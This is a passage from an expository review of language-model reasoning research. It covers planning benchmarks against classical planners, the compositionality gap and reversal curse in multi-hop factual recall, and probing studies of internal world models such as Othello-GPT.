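GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the 204 solved by LAMA, a planner that earlier studies often used as their standard of comparison. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are only four months apart, dated April and August 2025 in OpenAI's version labels. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, and Corrêa and colleagues think this difference in training probably explains the jump. DeepSeek-R1, an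 earlier reasoning model from another company, solved 157, which supports their explanation.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain. For the two language models, the second number is the score on the obfuscated version.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
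| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
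| Transport | Deliver packages by truck | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 problems depends on the choice of domains. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, by 15 problems in Rovers and 7 in Sokoban. Its largest gains were in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan mostly repeats the same short pattern. In Sokoban, by contrast, one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, but which planner is best is known only in hindsight. The result is good evidence that the best language models now compete with specialised planners, but weak evidence that they have overtaken them.

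It is much stronger evidence against the original claim. Several of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a lift problem. If errors were independent and never corrected, a model would need to make fewer than one error in about 2,500 steps to complete a plan of that length half the time. Recalling plans that look roughly right would not achieve an error rate that low.

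Some domains, however, permit a simple method. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This always works and needs no search, but it wastes moves when part of the initial arrangement is already correct. The model still has to track hundreds of blocks.

The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and typically took seconds per problem, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 problems, so anyone who relies on its plans has to check them. Kambhampati's advice therefore holds up better than his claim about the models' ability.

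### What the names contribute

Obfuscation hurts newer models much less than older ones. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of the 245 problems it had solved, while GPT-4.1 lost all 20 that it had solved. Gemini wrote many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Gemini's high score on the obfuscated problems does not seem to depend on recognising the original domains. Corrêa and colleagues read its chains of thought and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never identified the other four. If recognition explained the score, obfuscation should have lowered it more in the domains Gemini did not recognise. But the total fell by 7 problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Gemini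 may have recognised more than the researchers could see, because, according to Bohnet and colleagues, Google's public interface supplies only summaries of its reasoning.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner problems when the names were hidden than when they were visible. Hiding the names can hardly make a problem easier, so these gains suggest how much a score can vary when a model gets one attempt per problem.

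A study from October 2026 seems less encouraging. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, and 25, 19, 15 and 16 when 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the names were replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 40.0 per cent with all of them replaced. It never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions.

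The study is new, but it tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without the long reasoning training of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and Debnath and colleagues kept only problems small enough for a simple exhaustive search to solve within 12 steps. They expressly make no claim about the leading commercial models. Their figure fits the same trend as the results of Corrêa and colleagues.

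| Model | Test | Original names | All names replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 360 competition-style problems | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 40 small Blocksworld problems | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 competition-style problems | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 360 competition-style problems | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 competition-style problems | 233 | 203 | 13% |
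| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 360 competition-style problems | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 competition-style problems | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The size of the effect in Qwen is uncertain. With 40 problems, the margins of error around 67.5 and 40.0 per cent overlap slightly. On separate samples of 40, the same model solved 30 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35 per cent of disguised ones, which Debnath and colleagues cannot explain. But the same problems appear under every set of names, with the same shortest plans, so the loss, whatever its size, comes from the vocabulary.

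### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they believe classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nearly the opposite for one family of Blocksworld problems. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to find certain blocks in a set of towers and stack them in a given order.

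They chose problems whose shortest plan they could calculate. For the main sets, with at most one wanted block in each tower, the number of actions is

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2 · (k − 1)

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of wanted block b, and k is the number of wanted blocks. In the smallest problem of one set, the model must put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second. Moving each of these ten to the table takes two actions, and placing block 3 takes two more, which makes 22.

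That set has 33 problems, which range from 6 towers to 98. Gemini found a shortest plan for 16 of them, the longest with 536 actions. LAMA solved only the seven easiest, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none. In another set, Gemini had to dig one block out of very tall towers. It solved 13 of 48 problems, all with the shortest possible plans.

The comparison favors the model, because Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. More importantly, these problems need very little search. Each tower is independent of the others, so a solver that uncovers the blocks it needs and stacks them in order gets the shortest plan without searching, while a general planner, which isn't built to use this method, has to search.

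Bohnet and colleagues tested this by putting two wanted blocks in each tower and making the solver alternate between towers. Gemini then had to notice when it could move a block directly to its final place instead of putting it on the table first. With one wanted block per tower, it had found the shortest plan for 9 of 43 problems. With two, it did so for 5 of 50, and most of its other valid plans were about 25 to 35 per cent too long. (The paper's text puts the rate of valid plans at about 58 per cent in both sets, but its tables show 14 of 43 and 18 of 50.) Even so, Gemini's plans were often shorter than LAMA's. With 12 towers, Gemini used 182 actions and LAMA 260, while the minimum was 152.

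So Gemini can carry out a good method over hundreds of steps, but it is worse at finding a better method when the usual one wastes moves. It also cannot guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

The length of Gemini's reasoning also suggests that it works through the plan step by step in its chain of thought. In successful attempts, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. Failed attempts tended to use the most tokens, and some ended in nonsense, such as a plan of 16 actions for a problem that needs 1,614.

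To see whether Gemini relied on its knowledge of blocks, Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs. The table became a root node, the towers became branches, and "unstack" became an operation that detaches a node. Unlike replacing names alone, this also hides the familiar picture of a tower. Gemini solved 14 of the 48 tall-tower problems in this form, one more than in the original. On the set that grows to 98 towers, it found 14 shortest plans instead of 16. It failed on some easy problems but solved several large ones that it had missed in the Blocksworld version.

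### Models combined with planners

Monti and colleagues, whose corridor puzzles had exposed counting errors in reasoning models, also tried giving a model a planner. The results with a planner come from GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, because the other models they tried could not use the tools reliably. They supplied the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, and the model had to write only the task file. The planner then solved the task exactly as written.

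Accuracy improved only modestly. The task file contained a syntax error in only 7 of about 320 runs, so in most of the failed runs the planner returned a correct solution to the wrong problem. The model had miscounted the squares in the corridor and described one of the wrong length. A checker that rejects plans for breaking the rules cannot detect an error in the problem itself. Vertical corridors were the hardest, possibly because each square is on a new line of text.

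La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues built a more elaborate harness in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) and later tested it with newer models. A language model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, further calls to the model repair the PDDL files using error messages, and a planner produces the plan. The table shows each model's success rate on PlanBench, in per cent, first alone and then within this system. "Deceptive Logistics" is an obfuscated delivery problem.

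| PlanBench task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Deceptive Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash has nearly solved the disguised problems that early models failed. Adding a planner does not improve its scores, but it greatly improves those of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's low scores without a planner are odd, since the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent on the same four tasks. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning. If so, its scores reflect that setting more than the limit of its ability.

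The grading is also weaker than in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, rather than a validator, to judge whether each plan matched a reference answer. When they had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score on a PlanBench task varied by 6 to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain a score of 97 per cent on problems where early models scored close to zero, but it makes differences of a few points meaningless.

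They also repeated the longest corridor puzzles, of 90 to 100 squares. GPT-5-mini had solved about 13 per cent of these in Monti and colleagues' tests. Without a planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 76 per cent, which counts against Monti and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models have a basic limit on planning ahead. With the planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 20 per cent, so translating a problem into PDDL can introduce more errors than the planner removes.

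### Timetables, trips and staff rotas

Blocksworld has few rules, and they never conflict, whereas everyday planning often involves many requirements that affect one another. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a different project from PlanBench, generates more than 30 types of problem, including timetables, staff rotas, delivery routes and emergency response. Even the strongest models tested often fail to satisfy all the requirements at once.

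The method Zhao and colleagues used partly guarantees this result. One model writes a problem, another tries to solve it, and a third checks the solution. Whenever the solver succeeds, the software prompts for a version with more demanding constraints. The resulting set is useful for comparing models, but a low score on it is weak evidence of how often they would fail on ordinary rotas. Zhao and colleagues also used the problems for reinforcement learning, and the trained models improved on separate travel-planning tests.

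In everyday tasks, a model can also be marked wrong for reading an ambiguous problem differently from the answer key. On trip-planning problems from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 98.4 per cent. La Malfa and colleagues found that the key counts a day of travel as a day spent in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading but gives a different itinerary. If GPT-5.4 did the same, its low score reflects the wording of the problems more than its ability to plan a trip.

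## Combining facts without writing out the steps

The models that planned best also wrote at length before answering. To test what models can do without writing out steps, researchers have them answer immediately. Many of these tests use questions that require combining two facts, because these are about the simplest questions that need more than one step.

To answer "Where was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?", a model has to recall that John Boyne wrote the book, and then that Boyne was born in Dublin. Boyne is the bridge entity, meaning that both facts involve him but the question doesn't name him. A model with a chain of thought can write his name and start a new forward pass from there. A model that must answer immediately has to retrieve the name and use it inside the network before it produces the first word of the answer.

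### The compositionality gap

A model may get such a question wrong simply because it doesn't know who wrote the book. Press and others allowed for this in 2022 by also asking about each fact separately. What remains is the compositionality gap, the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts:

gap = 1 − (both facts and the combined question right) / (both facts right)

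If a model knows both facts for 80 questions but answers only 48 of them correctly, its gap is 40 per cent. Press and others tested the GPT-3 family, partly on the Compositional Celebrities question set. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reuses 6,547 of these questions, explains that each asks about an attribute of the country where a celebrity was born, so that country is the bridge. The GPT-3 models consistently failed to combine facts that they could state separately.

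*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again on newer models. It pooled four tasks with 100 examples each. One task was to give the birth year of a book's author, and another was to name the capital of the country where a national park is located. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering.

| Model | Written reasoning | Gap |
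|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | No | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | No | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | No | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | No | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31% |
| GPT-4o | No | 49% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but each increase in size helps less than the one before. The gap did not shrink between Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to large models because they know more facts, so their gap includes questions, probably more obscure ones, that are left out of a small model's score.

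The reasoning models still have a gap, which is odd because they could have written out the intermediate step. The prompt may be part of the reason. In the main tests, it contained ten solved examples and no description of the task, so a model could know both facts and still misjudge what the examples had in common.

*Omanic* (2026) found a similar gap with its own questions. Even when a model had answered every step correctly when asked separately, its direct answer to the whole question was right only about 60 per cent of the time, averaged over the models tested.

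### Guesses and memorised combinations

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's in the training text, or because the United States is often a good guess. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

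This filter can miss things, because searching all of a large model's training text is very difficult. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 chains. The models recalled the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

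Another of their experiments shows that a model can combine two facts in a single forward pass. They taught Llama 3 only that invented people had real things as favourites, such as the programming language Scala, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. No training text could have linked the invented person to the answer. The model was right about 20 per cent of the time. It knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it seems to have combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

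Practice at combining a particular fact with others also seems to matter. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests models on questions such as the birthday of a person's friend. For people who never appeared in a combined fact during training, the models learned single facts with up to 97 per cent accuracy but almost always failed to combine them.

### Facts that work in only one direction

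The compositionality gap concerns facts that a model can recall when asked. Whether it can recall a fact may depend on which part of the fact the question gives. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The sentences always put the name first for one set of 30 facts and the description first for another 30, with each fact phrased in 30 ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to new questions.

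| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model trained on "A is B" thus learned nothing measurable about "B is A". In the reverse direction, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, other training settings, more data, and additional facts shown in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern, but none of these changes helped.

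They also tested for this effect with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for the famous child of each of these parents, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in every pair, so the asymmetry is larger than the two percentages suggest. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each direction. GPT-4 might also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

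The likely cause is how gradient descent updates the weights. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable given A, but it doesn't train the model to get from B to A.

One remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, while keeping names and other chosen strings intact. For the same amount of computation, this gave far better results on reversed questions. A different training objective can also help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

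The simplest remedy is to put the fact in the prompt. A model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores facts, not from a misunderstanding of "is".

The reversal curse doesn't explain the compositionality gap, because testers check each fact in the direction that the combined question needs. A model can name Boyne when asked about the book and Dublin when asked about Boyne, but still fail to name Dublin when asked the combined question.

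### Why the second lookup fails

To join two facts in one forward pass, the model must retrieve the bridge early enough for a later layer to look up the second fact about it. Balesni and colleagues point out that if the network finds John Boyne in layer 20 but stores his birthplace only in layer 10, it is too late to look up the birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time.

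Some evidence supports this account. In an experiment cited in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Biran and others copied a model's internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one. This gave the network another chance to use the bridge and corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers.

But storing the facts in the right order is not enough. When Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 to learn the facts leading to the bridge in layers 0 to 12 and the facts leading on from it in layers 12 to 24, the model still could not combine them. They suspect that the bridge is in the wrong form, because training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as a word to be written, while looking up her birthplace requires the form the network uses when it reads the name.

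Two later studies found mismatches of this kind. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small 8-layer network from scratch on artificial facts. It learned to join new pairs, but only if the second fact had already appeared in some combined question during training. Otherwise, the lower layers found the bridge but the upper layers failed to use it. For a single fact, the lower layers do all the looking up and the upper layers only turn the result into a word, so the upper layers had never learned to look up facts. When the network instead ran one set of layers twice, the layers that could look up facts were able to do so again, and the network succeeded on all the types of pair it had failed on before.

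Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained existing models on false facts about real people, such as a new citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the person's new country almost every time, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they gave the right name only about 30 per cent of the time. Shi then replaced the network's internal state at the words "the country she is a citizen of" with the state produced by the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, this change alone raised accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent, because the knowledge of heads of state was still intact.

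Shi turned this into a remedy by adding a term to the training objective:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the network's internal state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, and e is its state when it reads the bridge's name. Training makes the difference between them small, while another term keeps similar facts about other people unchanged. Qwen then answered 71 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for its original facts.

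The layer-by-layer picture doesn't explain every correct answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the intermediate word when Llama 3 found a word's opposite and translated it into Spanish, but they couldn't detect the director's name when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found the expected order in two-step questions but not in longer ones. In four-step questions, the final answer could become readable in Llama 3 before the first intermediate answer did, at about layer 4 on average compared with layer 6. They think the model recalls many things associated with the question at once and then picks one, which is closer to making an educated guess than to looking up each fact in turn.

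### Answers without reasoning in 2026

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *ImplicitHop*. They tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, using chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They removed any chain with a shortcut, such as a direct link between two entities that should be several steps apart. When testing memory, they used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. When they put the facts in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 decoy chains, so that neither memory nor association could help.

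Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were right every time when the prompt contained the two facts, but only 37 to 64 per cent of the time when they had to recall them from memory. When they had to recall four facts, none was right more than 12 per cent of the time.

Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. Kimi scored 99 per cent with three facts, 81 with four, 58 with five and 29 with six. Each additional fact reduced the score by a larger proportion than the last, whereas a constant risk of error per step would reduce it by the same proportion each time. One would expect this pattern if the model were running out of layers.

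Models can also fail to combine facts when the prompt contains all of them. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The two-step task requires considering several branches and ruling out the direct neighbours. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, that failed at a much easier task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and the best models scored about 50. Models therefore don't automatically combine facts in the prompt, and probably learn to do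 so only with greater size or more training.

Commercial models have similar trouble. Brauer and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered only 18 per cent of three-step questions correctly when it had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose to 34 per cent with 300 meaningless counting tokens between the question and the answer. Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in open models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 solved 31 per cent of small systems of equations without filler tokens and 61 per cent with them.

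Filler tokens of this kind cannot add sequential steps, because they are fixed in advance and carry no result from the last layer back to the first. They do give the network more positions to work at in parallel. Brauer and colleagues read the internal states at these positions and found the intermediate values there, appearing in the same order across layers as in an ordinary forward pass. So the number of layers is not the only limit on direct answers.

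### Where the gains in reasoning came from

Direct answers have improved with model size, as the Llama 3 results show, but by much less than answers with written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro could produce Blocksworld plans hundreds of actions long when it wrote out its reasoning, but it failed at most questions that needed three facts when it had to answer directly. The tasks differ, and it may not have known some of the facts, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference. Most of the progress in long reasoning since 2022 seems to have come from teaching models to write useful steps rather than from improving what they can do in one pass. Tests with reasoning switched off may somewhat exaggerate the gap between direct and reasoned answers, because reasoning models rarely had to answer directly in training.

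Writing out the steps gives a model extra depth and also puts intermediate answers in the context. Once a model has written "John Boyne", the name is available from the first layer of the next forward pass, in the form that the lookup needs. Models combine facts in the context much better than facts in memory, and a chain of thought moves facts from memory into the context. It probably helps less against the reversal curse, because a model that cannot recall the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no name to write down. It could still list likely film stars and check each one's mother.

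## Internal models of board games, streets and orbits

The tests so far judged language models by their answers. The claim that they have no world model is about what happens inside the network, and correct answers alone can't settle it, because a model might produce them from memorised patterns. Researchers have therefore studied much smaller networks, each trained from scratch on one kind of sequence, such as the moves of a board game or the positions of a planet. The network is given only the sequences, but the researchers also know the state behind each one, such as where the pieces stand, so they can check whether the network represents it.

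### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs at the start. Each disc placed must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) represented each game as a list of the squares played, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens. The list omits who moved and which discs changed colour, and a disc can change colour many times, so working out the board from the list takes a lot of calculation.

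Othello-GPT is an 8-layer network trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello. It started with random weights and no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time.

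To rule out memorisation, the group chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label by multiplying every number in that state by a fixed weight and adding the results. A two-layer probe can also combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at the network layer where it did best.

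| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is an important control because a flexible probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves, even if the network doesn't represent the board. The two-layer probe did badly on the untrained network, so its success on the trained network must come mostly from what the network learned in training.

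If the errors were independent, an error rate of 1.7 per cent per square would mean that only about one board in three was completely right (0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33).

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes a 2023 follow-up in which Nanda and others replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, the error rate of linear probes fell below 10 per cent.

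The new labels suit the task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. They also explain the earlier failure. Suppose one number in the network is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is, but a linear probe can only add. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even though the network represents the board in a simple form.

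### Changing the board

A probe shows that the board is readable. To find out whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues changed the internal state in the middle of a calculation. They chose one square, say a white disc at E6, and adjusted the state x until the probe read that disc as black:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe reads, B′ is the board the researchers want, L measures the difference between them, and α is the size of each step. The method uses gradient descent, as in training, but changes the network's internal state instead of its weights.

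Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc because it could still use information from before the edit. The group therefore repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen point to the last.

If the network uses the board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board. The group tested 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot, and counted how many moves the predictions wrongly included or omitted, compared with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones.

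The result for impossible positions is the stronger evidence, because no training game could have contained them. The network therefore cannot have been reproducing what usually follows such positions. It must have combined the squares, including the altered one, using something close to the rules of the game.

### When a readable state goes unused

Probes without such edits are much weaker evidence. Suppose a network's internal state is a list of 512 numbers, and the board can be read from the first half, but the later layers use only the second half. A probe would read the board perfectly, but erasing the board information from the first half would not change the network's output. With hundreds of numbers to combine, even a linear probe has a good chance of finding some pattern that the network never uses.

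*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition based on these concerns. Under this definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal state. Further conditions exclude trivial cases.

| Term | Condition | Othello-GPT |
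|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads the state from the input | Probes do badly on the untrained network |
| Emergent | No simple function reads the state from the output | Different boards can allow the same moves |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | Not shown |
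| Local | The model works only for some inputs | All inputs are Othello games |

The colour of a disc meets the first condition, but whether a square is occupied does not, since anyone can tell that from the list of moves.

The definition deliberately covers only the current state and leaves out how actions change it, which many people consider the point of a world model. It also concerns only a network's internals, so a program that played noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table would have no world model.

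### Routes through a city

Other researchers instead judge a network by what its outputs imply. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and others trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, which might suggest they had learned the street map.

Legal turns are poor evidence of an internal model. A toy world from a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), shows why. An agent stands at one of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay, but it can't step off either end. All the trained networks proposed a legal move 100 per cent of the time. A program that always wrote "stay" would do the same without any information about where the agent was.

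The 2024 study therefore compared whole routes. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes reach different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The networks did badly on these comparisons. The map their routes implied contained nonexistent streets, and the networks often failed when forced to take a detour.

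Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the method works only for worlds with a finite number of states in which each action has one definite result. They also note that it needs a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for how probable a continuation must be before the network counts as accepting it.

The result on detours matters in practice because a network that has learned only typical routes can't work out a way around a closed road, as a driver who knows the streets can. But the network may still represent part of the city correctly and use that representation unreliably, so a faulty map in its outputs doesn't show that it contains no map.

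### Two scores for learning a new task

The 2025 paper tests whether a network uses the state when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when it has little data. Unlike the probes described so far, this method doesn't involve examining the network's internal state.

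They invent a task by giving each state a label of 0 or 1 at random. They then train the network further on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. After repeating this with many random labellings, they calculate two scores:

- R, for respecting state, is the share of cases in which the network predicts the same label for two inputs in the same state.
- D, for distinguishing state, is the share of cases in which it predicts different labels for two inputs in different states.

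Suppose inputs A and B lead to state 1, and inputs C and D lead to state 2. With two states there are four possible labellings. The table shows three imaginary networks' predictions for A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Perfect network | Network that treats B as state 2 | Network that always predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
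| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| R | 8/8 = 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 1 |
| D | 8/16 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0/16 = 0 |

R counts two pairs, A with B and C with D, in each of four tasks, for 8 comparisons. D counts the four mixed pairs in each task, for 16 comparisons. A perfect network scores 1 on R but only 0.5 on D, because two different states get the same random label half the time. The paper rescales its published scores so that 1 is perfect on both.

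The example also shows why the method needs two scores. The network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R, so its failure shows up only in D. A network that guessed at random would average 0.5 on both, which would look perfect for D but poor for R.

The next table gives the rescaled scores for two types of network, with R listed first. Mamba-2 is an alternative to the transformer that carries a running summary from one token to the next. The untrained networks learned the invented tasks without first learning to predict moves.

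| Network | Five positions in a row | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.47 / 0.90 |
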